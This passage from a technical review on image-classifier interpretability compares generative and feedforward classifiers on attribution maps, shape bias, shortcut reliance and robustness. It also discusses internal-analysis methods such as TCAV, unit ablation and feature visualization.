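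A token with a high score may not help decide the label. If its probability is 8% given either "heron" or "goose", it supports both labels equally. Chen and colleagues therefore also subtract the map for one class from the map for another to explain why the classifier chose "heron" rather than "goose". In the basic classifier, these differences add up exactly to the log-likelihood for "heron" minus that for "goose".

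Their improved classifier makes the split less exact. It combines the likelihoods of several slightly noisy versions of the picture, because a barely visible disturbance changed 69% of the tokens and noticeably altered the likelihood. A map of one version therefore does not fully account for the label, and it may also score tokens that an almost identical photograph would not contain.

The scores also depend on the order in which the model predicts the tokens. Suppose a gull and a lake always appear together, in 80% of waterbird pictures and 20% of landbird pictures. If the gull comes first, it adds log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4, to the lead of "waterbird". The lake then adds log(1 ÷ 1) = 0, because it was certain to follow in both classes. If the lake comes first, it adds 1.4 and the gull adds 0. A score of 0 can therefore mean that a token is irrelevant or that earlier tokens already provided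 the same information.

This may help to explain why accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 83.3% to 65.0% when Chen and colleagues used larger models, even though these generated more realistic images. They think larger models are so good at predicting fine details from the coarser grids that the class hardly matters, even if it is wrong. That would leave less mutual information for a map to show.

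In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) studied how the order in which a model predicts image tokens affects classification. They used RandAR, which can predict the 256 tokens of a photograph in any order. The model labelled some photographs correctly with one order and incorrectly with another. With a single order, the tokens that favoured the correct class over another tended to cover only part of the object. Averaging over 20 random orders revealed more of the object's shape and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 67.0% to 76.9%.

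SHAP averages over orders in much the same way, but it needs a baseline to fill in the missing regions. RandAR was trained to predict tokens from whichever ones came before, so it doesn't need a baseline, which is an advantage over post-hoc methods that do. A larger version of RandAR reached 81.3% accuracy, close to the 82.7% of DINOv2, a strong feedforward model of similar size.

### Error maps in diffusion classifiers

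To classify with a diffusion model, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, add random noise to a photograph and have the network predict that noise once for each class. They repeat this with different noise and choose the class with the lowest average error:

error of a class = average of ‖noise − predicted noise given the class‖²

The correct class should help the network work out the image beneath the noise. With this approach, a model trained on ImageNet reached 77.5% accuracy at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels and 79.1% at 512 by 512.

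A weighted version of this error gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. But the theoretically correct weights reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 71.6%, so Li and colleagues use a plain average, which only loosely measures how likely the picture is. This average also varies greatly with the noise. The difference between two classes varies much less if both get the same noise, and only this difference affects the label.

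The squared error is a sum over positions, so it too can be shown as a map. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) drew a related map. They gave the model a description, had it remove the noise in a single step, and marked where the result differed from the photograph. In a picture of a carrot and an aubergine, the largest differences were on the aubergine, even when the description was "a purple carrot and another object".

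Fathi and colleagues point out that the map does not prove the model applied the description to the wrong object, so they ran the full denoising process on a picture of a table and a clock, with the description "a square table and another object". Square shapes appeared on the clock, while the table stayed much the same. When they left out the word "square", the shapes did not appear. This comparison is stronger evidence than the map because it shows the effect of changing the description.

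Fathi and colleagues also used the maps to explain why diffusion classifiers neglect small objects. The classifier had to choose between a correct description and one with a single wrong object. It was right 95.3% of the time when the wrong object replaced the largest one in the picture, and 58.5% when it replaced a smaller one. OpenCLIP, a feedforward model with the same text encoder, scored 99.7% and 76.8%. They attribute the diffusion classifier's larger drop to summing the error over all positions. For example, a wrong description might raise the error by 0.05 at each of 100 positions on a cup, which adds 5. If it also lowered the error by 0.001 at each of 10,000 positions on a table, that would subtract 10, and the classifier would choose the wrong description.

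This explanation is plausible, but the maps support it only indirectly because each one shows the error under a single description. A region with a large error under both descriptions looks bright on both maps but does not affect the choice. Identifying the regions that determined the label requires subtracting one map from the other.

A diffusion classifier can also produce its own counterfactual images. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025), the model partly obscures a chest X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion with noise, then restores it once as "healthy" and once as "diseased". The difference between the two results shows what the model associates with the disease. The same network generates the images and classifies them, whereas StylEx uses separate networks for these tasks.

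The model draws images and chooses labels in different ways, however. To draw an image, it removes noise in 256 steps, with a setting that exaggerates the effect of the class. To choose a label, it makes 501 comparisons of the errors and picks the class that wins more often. Favero and colleagues call these classifiers "intrinsically explainable" and support this with example images, but they do not test whether the regions that changed were the ones that decided the comparisons.

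### Built-in maps compared with post-hoc maps

If a built-in map describes a classifier better than a post-hoc one, it should do better on tests of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues compared token-wise mutual information with LIME and SHAP on insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove the highest-ranked tokens first. They ran the tests before and after fine-tuning the model to make photographs more likely under the correct class and less likely under a wrong one.

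| Model | Test | LIME | SHAP | Built-in map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Before fine-tuning | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.192 | 0.432 | 0.346 |
| After fine-tuning | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.944 |
| After fine-tuning | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.614 | 0.746 | 0.605 |

LIME was clearly better on the original model. After fine-tuning, the built-in map scored better, but only by 0.005 and 0.009. Chen and colleagues say that fine-tuning improved explainability because the maps became more focused on the object. The scores are less clear evidence of improvement, because the built-in map's insertion score improved but its deletion score got much worse, as did the deletion scores of LIME and SHAP.

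A post-hoc method such as LIME can beat a map taken from the model's own sum, probably because the tests track the probability of the correct class, which depends on how that class compares with all the others. LIME estimates each token's effect on this probability. Mutual information is an exact value from inside the model, but it compares the class with no class at all, so it gives a high score to a token that fits herons and geese equally well, even though that token doesn't help tell them apart.

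The tests were also unusually favourable to explanations that treat the tokens separately. Chen and colleagues calculated each token's log-likelihood once, using the complete image, and "removed" a token by leaving its term out of the sum. This avoids showing the classifier strange images. But a removed token still influences the predictions for finer grids, so the tests do not show what would happen if that part of the image were missing.

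Other evidence that generative classifiers are interpretable comes from how realistic their images are. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) compared an ordinary classifier with a generative one made of ten networks, each trained to separate one CIFAR-10 class from the other nine. Both classifiers were trained with adversarial perturbations. Yin then altered images until they fitted a different class and measured how far the results were from real training images using FID, a standard score where lower is better. The generative classifier scored 37.9 and the ordinary one 43.7, and Yin concluded that the generative classifier was more interpretable. Realistic images are easier for people to understand, which makes them more plausible as explanations, but FID does not measure whether they describe one classifier more faithfully than the other.

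The case for generative classifiers is therefore strongest where the likelihood itself is useful, because it can show that no class fits an image and can score part of an image without filling in the rest. There is only weak evidence that their maps are more faithful than those of feedforward classifiers, because none of these studies applied the same faithfulness test to both a generative classifier's built-in map and a good post-hoc map of a feedforward classifier.

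### The cost of classifying one image

The invertible network processes a photograph once and then measures the distance from its code to each class centre. Autoregressive and diffusion classifiers have to run the network separately for each class, and diffusion classifiers also have to repeat this for many samples of noise. Chen and colleagues measured the cost on 100 ImageNet classes in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations:

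| Classifier | GFLOPs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 91.9% |
| Invertible, β = 1 | 9.2 | 51.1% |
| Autoregressive, basic | 14,105 | 83.3% |
| Autoregressive, improved | 4,649 | 89.3% |
| Diffusion | 415,056 | 90.3% |

The invertible network's accuracy is surprisingly low, given that Mackowiak and colleagues reported 67.3% for the same β on all 1,000 classes, a harder task. They averaged predictions over ten crops of each photograph, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

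The improved autoregressive classifier needs less computation than the basic one because it uses the coarser grids to rule out most classes early. Li and colleagues also rule out unlikely classes early, but their method still took about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet photograph with Stable Diffusion, a large model that generates images from text. Classifying one of Favero and colleagues' medical images, which had only two possible classes, took 3.72 seconds. Sudakov and colleagues report that their autoregressive classifier is up to 25 times as fast as diffusion classifiers, even though it averages over several orders.

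The amount of compute a classifier needs matters for explanation as well as speed. With the compute that the diffusion classifier in the table uses to label one image, someone could run ResNet-50 about 100,000 times. Covering a photograph with a grey square at 4,356 positions, as Agarwal and Nguyen did, would use about 4% of those runs. The rest could be used to check whether edits to the photograph change its label.

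## Do generative classifiers rely on better evidence than feedforward ones?

A classifier can rely on evidence that people can read but would not use themselves. BagNet's patch scores, which are exact and easy to read, showed that it often recognized a fish by the fingers holding it. Conversely, another network might recognize the fish by its body, through a computation that nobody can follow. Several research groups have argued that generative classifiers use better evidence than feedforward ones. They tested this mostly with features that people can name, such as an object's shape, texture and background.

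### Cats with elephant skin

People recognize a cat by its shape even in a line drawing. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks do the same, using images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures from 16 categories, and used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. A program then repainted the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 test images.

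An answer counts as a shape decision if it names the object that supplied the shape, and as a texture decision if it names the one that supplied the texture. The result is a single number:

shape bias = shape decisions ÷ (shape decisions + texture decisions)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, and ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. The other three networks, all convolutional, scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

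A classifier's shape bias depends heavily on its training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. BagNet, which uses only small patches of an image, had the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones when the patches were 9 pixels wide.

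### Removing one property at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute both the test and its conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the texture pictures also contained shapes, since a "clock texture" consists of many small clocks. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image. People also answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

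Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shapes of parts. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping most edges, and converting to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered photographs. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a feedforward model that learned to match images with captions.

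| Classifier | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But their smoothing removed less texture than their shuffling removed shape. By their own measurements, this kind of smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while shuffling 36 pieces leaves about 18% of the shape. The ResNet-50 might have done much worse if the smoothing had also left only about 18% of the texture.

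The two groups also distinguish shape from texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would say that it also contains the local shapes of the bottles. Both sets of results are consistent with a ResNet-50 that relies on small details and is less sensitive than people are to how those details are arranged.

The shape-bias score has another weakness because it is a ratio. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they recognized the shape in 4% of the test images and the texture in 21%, on average, which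 corresponds to a shape bias of 16%. When the same networks could choose only from the preselected categories, they recognized the shape in an average of 20% of the same images and the texture in 30%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%.

Many of the textures are also hard for people to recognize. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured how far they agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from the difficulty of recognizing the textures.

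*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which weakening a model's use of texture cannot raise its score. The test uses generated sets of 16 square pieces. Each set forms one animal or object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different one, such as an elephant, in another. A model gets a point only if it recognizes both. With nine categories, guessing would succeed once in 81 attempts.

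The best of the 86 models were feedforward transformers, and they came close to human performance. A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned from captions, scored 77.8%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Training on repainted photographs greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed this score. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a model recognizes whole shapes, and a model can recognize them without being generative.

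### Text-to-image models used as classifiers

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) applied the shape-or-texture test to two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and one autoregressive model, Parti. All three generate images from text, and none had been trained to classify. Each model's answer was the category whose description, "a bad photo of a [category]", best fitted the image.

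Jaini and colleagues also used 16 other sets of unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or rotated photographs, and compared the models' mistakes with people's. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Error consistency measures how far their agreement exceeds this:

error consistency = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

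If the two classifiers agree on 78% of images, their error consistency is 0.10 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.31. The accuracy and error consistency in this table are averages over all 17 sets. ViT-22B is a very large feedforward transformer.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
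| CLIP, one description per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

People had an average shape bias of 96%, so all three generative models were at human level. Imagen's mistakes were also the most similar to people's, although people agreed with each other considerably more. The advantage in accuracy is less clear. ViT-22B was more accurate than any of the generative models, and CLIP equalled Imagen when given 80 descriptions of each class. All three generative models were much worse than people at recognizing rotated photographs.

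Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion models favour shape because they learn from noisy images, in which fine texture disappears before large outlines do. They tested this by adding the same kind of noise to a ResNet-50's training and test images. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, which shows that a feedforward network can acquire most of this bias without learning to generate images. But its accuracy on unusual images fell from 56% to 43%, and its mistakes became less like people's.

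Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Parti does not learn by removing noise and still has a shape bias of 92%. The three generative models also learned from captioned images instead of ImageNet labels, which may have increased their shape bias. Resolution may also matter, because Imagen received the test images at 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking a picture that much removes fine texture. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that differences in resolution, model size and training data make the comparison imperfect.

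### Why a generative model might learn more than the shortcut

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) makes the most direct claim about shortcuts, based on what happens during training. If a feedforward network has learned to recognize only the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and confidently predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water, its loss is close to 0 on most of the waterbird pictures. Learning about beaks and feathers would then reduce that loss very little. The loss is still large on the few pictures of waterbirds on land, but the network can reduce it by memorizing them.

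A generative classifier has to model the whole image. Recognizing the water does not help it much in modeling the pixels of the beak, so it has to learn about the bird as well. It must also give the bird enough weight when choosing a label, and Li and colleagues argue that it will if the bird is more consistently associated with the label than the background is.

They trained diffusion classifiers on four image datasets and compared them with ResNets, including some trained with methods designed to prevent shortcuts. "Hardest" in the table means the group of images with the lowest accuracy, images from a new source, or both, depending on the dataset.

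| Dataset | Standard ResNet, average | Standard ResNet, hardest | Best ResNet, hardest | Generative, average | Generative, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour in portraits (CelebA) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

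The generative classifier did best on the hardest images in all four datasets, but its lead over the best ResNet on CelebA was only half a point. The large difference on Waterbirds needs three qualifications.

All the classifiers started from random weights, which made the comparison fairer but put the ResNets far below their usual level. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds, reached 60.0% accuracy on its worst group. Li and colleagues tried a pretrained ResNet-50 only on CelebA, where pretraining helped but left most of the gap.

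The generative classifier also benefited from outside data, because it worked with codes from an image encoder trained on other images. When Li and colleagues replaced this encoder with a simple one fitted to Waterbirds alone, accuracy on the worst group fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still far above 32.2%, but the original encoder accounts for 18 points of the 47-point gap. On the tissue slides, the simple encoder worked better.

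Finally, the generative classifier was more accurate on Waterbirds overall. When Li and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy against average accuracy, the generative classifier fell on the same trend line as the ResNets. A ResNet with an average accuracy of 96.8% might therefore have done equally well on the worst group. On CelebA, the generative classifier did better on the worst group than its average accuracy would predict, which is stronger evidence that it relied less on the shortcut.

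Li and colleagues tested their explanation mainly on text. In a task about toxic comments, the training signal from typical examples soon faded for a feedforward model but not for a generative one. They also trained a feedforward model to predict the text itself, without giving it the class first. Its accuracy on the worst group stayed at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier. The model therefore had to learn how the data differ between classes, not just model the data.

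### When the shortcut is more consistent

Li and colleagues also studied an artificial example that shows when the argument fails. The label y is 1 or −1. A core feature equals y plus random variation with standard deviation σ, and a spurious feature agrees with y 90% of the time. There are also many irrelevant features. The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis, a classic method that fits a bell-shaped cluster to each class. If the features vary independently within each class, the weight of each one is

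weight = difference between the two class averages ÷ variance within a class

Suppose the spurious feature is always 1 or −1. Its class averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 ÷ 0.36 = 4.4. If σ is 0.15, the core feature's weight is 2 ÷ 0.0225 = 89, and the spurious feature has little influence. If σ is 0.6, the core feature's weight drops to 2 ÷ 0.36 = 5.6, and the spurious feature has almost as much influence as the core feature.

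In simulations with σ = 0.15, the generative method gave the spurious feature almost no weight after only 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression, its feedforward counterpart, needed thousands. With σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the examples where the spurious feature was misleading. A generative classifier relies more on consistent features, which are not guaranteed to be the ones a person would choose. For example, if trees and shadows often hide the birds but the lake is always visible, the lake may be the more consistent feature.

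### Changing the background

Fathi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about backgrounds. They used Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier without further training and compared it with OpenCLIP on 20 ImageNet classes. An image generator had replaced the backgrounds of the photographs but kept the objects. In one version, the new background suited the class name. In others, it followed an automatic caption or had a conflicting colour or texture. The table shows how many images each model labelled correctly.

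| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Suited to the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Based on a caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 points with conflicting colours and 19 with conflicting textures, while OpenCLIP lost 6 and 7. Fathi and colleagues put OpenCLIP's loss at about 2 points, which does not match their own results. When the background was removed, the diffusion classifier lost 10 points and OpenCLIP lost less than half a point.

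They attribute this, like the neglect of small objects, to large regions dominating the summed error. The error on the object was 40–50% of the error on the background in ordinary scenes, and 25–35% when the background had a conflicting colour or texture.

Only differences between classes affect the label, so this explanation works only if the class name changes how well the model predicts the background. The second row of the table suggests that it does, since backgrounds that suited the class name raised accuracy by almost 6 points.

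Fathi and colleagues found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. Its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 26.7% when the background texture changed, though it is a weak test case because it misclassified most of the original photographs. Diffusion classifiers did have an advantage in a different task, matching a property to the right object, such as deciding which of two objects is square. Stable Diffusion 2 was correct more often than OpenCLIP in five of seven categories of this task.

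### How both results can be true

Adding up errors cannot be the whole cause of the background problem. Li and colleagues' classifier also adds up errors, and the background also takes up much of the picture in Waterbirds. The classifier still got 79.4% of the pictures right in the worst group, where the background points to the wrong label.

A more likely cause is what each model learned about its classes. The classifier in Li and colleagues' experiment learned from labelled birds, including some on the "wrong" background, so it had evidence that a waterbird can appear on land. Stable Diffusion learned from captions, which describe whole pictures. If most pictures with the caption "a camel" show sand, a good model of those pictures will give sand a high probability for that caption, and the absence of sand will count as evidence against "camel". This is a mistake only if the user wants a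 label for the animal alone.

The two studies also used very different baselines. One used ResNets trained from scratch on a few thousand bird images, which are weak classifiers, while the other used OpenCLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. A diffusion classifier could easily fall between the two. The results do not directly conflict, because neither study tested the other's models, but they do rule out the general claim that generative classifiers ignore backgrounds.

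Chen and colleagues made a more even comparison, using models that were all trained on ImageNet. They tested the models on 100 classes of ordinary photographs, on sketches, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places. MeanFlow, like the diffusion model, is a generator that learned to turn noise into images, but it uses a different method.

| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | ObjectNet |
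|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 34.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/32) | 91.9% | 55.2% | 30.4% |
| Diffusion | 90.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% |
| MeanFlow | 50.3% | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| Autoregressive, improved | 89.3% | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Invertible, β = 1 | 51.1% | 14.6% | 4.0% |

The diffusion classifier did better than ResNet-50 on sketches, but the autoregressive and invertible classifiers did worse. Chen and colleagues infer that robustness to sketches probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective itself. This fits the rise in shape bias when Jaini and colleagues added noise to a ResNet-50's images. MeanFlow's 3.9% fits less well, although its accuracy on ordinary photographs was so low that the result is weak evidence about sketches in particular.

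The table shows that a generative objective is neither sufficient nor necessary for doing well on sketches. Two of the classifiers that have one did badly, and the feedforward transformer did about as well as the diffusion classifier. On ObjectNet, every generative classifier did worse than both feedforward networks.

### Damaged and manipulated images

The invertible classifier's design closely follows that of ResNet-50, so comparing the two is another test of the generative objective. Mackowiak and colleagues compared them on the damaged photographs they also used to test the invertible classifier's likelihoods. They scored each classifier's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an early network that gets 100 by definition, so lower scores are better. ResNet-50 scored 78.2. The invertible classifier scored 83.4 when trained only to classify and 98.5 with β = 1, the version trained with the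 most emphasis on modelling images.

Some of this difference comes from the generative classifier's lower accuracy on undamaged photographs, but damage also increased its error rate by more than it increased ResNet-50's, at every value of β. The generative classifier did become less certain when images were damaged, which is useful if a person can check the doubtful cases.

Adversarial perturbations had to change the pixels about twice as much to fool the generative classifier as to fool ResNet-50. The generative classifier's likelihoods could also expose some of the attacks, even when the attacker tried to keep the likelihoods looking normal. The need for larger changes suggests that the classifier depends somewhat less on patterns that people cannot see, but the attacks still succeeded, so it must still use such patterns.

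## From image features to the network's internal computation

Most of the experiments so far changed a picture and recorded what happened to the output. They can show which features a classifier responds to, but not which steps lead from the picture to the label. The two-patch classifier, whose score is f = a + b − ab for bird a and water b, shows why. A network could compute this score in either of two ways:

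bird first: a + (1 − a)b

water first: b + (1 − b)a

Both formulas expand to a + b − ab. The bird-first network counts the bird in full and adds the water only to the extent that the bird is missing. The water-first network does the reverse.

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP use only the outputs for altered pictures. The two networks give the same output for every possible picture, so they get the same importance scores, and the same counterfactual images work for both. Their gradients are also the same. Software calculates gradients by working backwards through the layers, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps are, so Integrated Gradients can't distinguish the networks either. Collecting more maps or editing more pictures would not reveal a difference between them.

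An experiment inside the network would. Suppose each network has one unit for the bird's term and one for the water's, and someone switches a unit off by forcing its output to 0. For the original photograph, where a = b = 1, the results are:

| Network | Bird unit | Water unit | Score | Score with bird unit off | Score with water unit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird first | a = 1 | (1 − a)b = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
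| Water first | (1 − b)a = 0 | b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This difference matters to an engineer who wants to repair or shrink the network, because removing the bird unit would ruin the score in one network and leave it unchanged in the other. Someone who only wants to know how the label depends on the picture can ignore the difference.

LRP does distinguish these two networks, giving all the relevance to the bird in one and to the water in the other. But it is not a reliable guide to a network's steps in general. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that, in networks whose only nonlinear operation is ReLU, the version of LRP with a small ε in the denominator is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. This version therefore depends only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues' pair of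 ReLU networks gets different LRP scores only if the calculation leaves out the constants that the networks add to their sums. With the constants included, the two inputs get scores of 3 and −1 in both networks.

Other versions depend on the steps in a misleading way. The z⁺ rule passes relevance back only along positive contributions. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a test of this rule on a VGG-19 network in which some regions of the image could not affect the class score. Researchers added units that carried signals from those regions but cancelled out in the next layer. The outputs stayed the same, but nearly all the relevance moved to those regions. The map reflected the signals that the altered network carried and left out their cancellation.

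Many researchers now study the inside of the network directly. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed, 31% were about concept-based explanations and 19% about internal computations, compared with 18% about attribution.

### Directions for named properties

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how sensitive a network's prediction of a class is to a property the user chooses, such as "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed it for networks that are already trained (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017), so, unlike in a concept bottleneck model, the property does not have to be part of the training data.

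The user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v, at right angles to the boundary between them, represents "striped". For a photograph x of a zebra, the sensitivity is

S(x) = (gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the layer's activations) · v

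This is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it is positive:

TCAV = number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0 ÷ number of zebra photographs

Any set of pictures yields some direction, which may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep a result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this check correctly ruled out a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

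"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. In some training sets the caption always matched the picture, and in others a random word often replaced it. To find out what each of four networks relied on, the paper measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. Accuracy on cabs was high in every network, and the picture had a higher TCAV score than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions in training became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture.

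The agreement is encouraging, but the accuracy test has the same weakness as covering one patch at a time. A network that is accurate without captions may still use them when they are present. TCAV also shares a weakness with gradients. In a layer with one activation for the bird and one for the water, both sensitivities would be 0 for the original two-patch photograph.

A direction also represents whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues learned a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the CEOs' suits, so "CEO" would be a poor name for that direction.

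The method can still help find errors. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with higher grades had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

### Switching units off

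TCAV estimates the effect of a tiny change to a network's internal computation, while Bau and colleagues measured the effect of a large one. They matched units in their scene classifier to visual concepts, then switched off one unit at a time by forcing its output to 0. Each time, they measured how accurately the network could still tell each type of scene from all the others. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

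For ski resorts, the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. These are the results of removing different groups of units:

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

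The network therefore used a small group of units for ski resorts and mostly other units for other scenes. The pattern held across all the scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average.

This is strong evidence that the units matter, because Bau and colleagues ranked them on training pictures and measured the effect on new ones. It is weaker evidence that their importance comes from detecting snow or trees. A unit's name is only its best match among the available concepts, and switching the unit off also removes everything else it responds to.

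Removing a unit, which researchers call ablation, can also fail to reveal that the unit matters. Several units in the scene classifier matched the same concept, so one may compensate for the loss of another. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) also reports that removing one unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy for some classes. Someone who measured only overall accuracy could wrongly conclude that the unit did nothing.

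### Images made to excite a unit

Feature visualization shows what a unit responds to by making an image that excites it. The software starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels

Without further restrictions, the result is usually high-frequency noise, much like an adversarial perturbation. Researchers therefore smooth the gradient and shift or rotate the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

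The images sometimes show things that the class name doesn't mention. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier image, made to activate a network's "dumbbell" unit, that showed an arm holding the dumbbell. They then used TCAV, with 30 pictures for each concept, and found that "arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts they tried.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such images can be completely wrong about how a unit behaves on photographs. They took a unit F that responded to feathers and a unit D that responded to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. Then they combined them into a new unit A. With k as a large constant, the circuit amounts to

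B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k = 100, D = 5 and F = 8. For a photograph, E = 1, so B = 0, C = 8 and A = 8, which is the feather unit's activation. For an artificial image, E = 0, so B = 5, C = 0 and A = 5, which is the doughnut unit's activation. Feature visualization therefore draws doughnuts for a unit that, in real photographs, responds only to feathers.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. They could swap the units' images around or replace them with the Mona Lisa, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same image without changing accuracy. This worked because artificial images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they could add units that did not activate on photographs.

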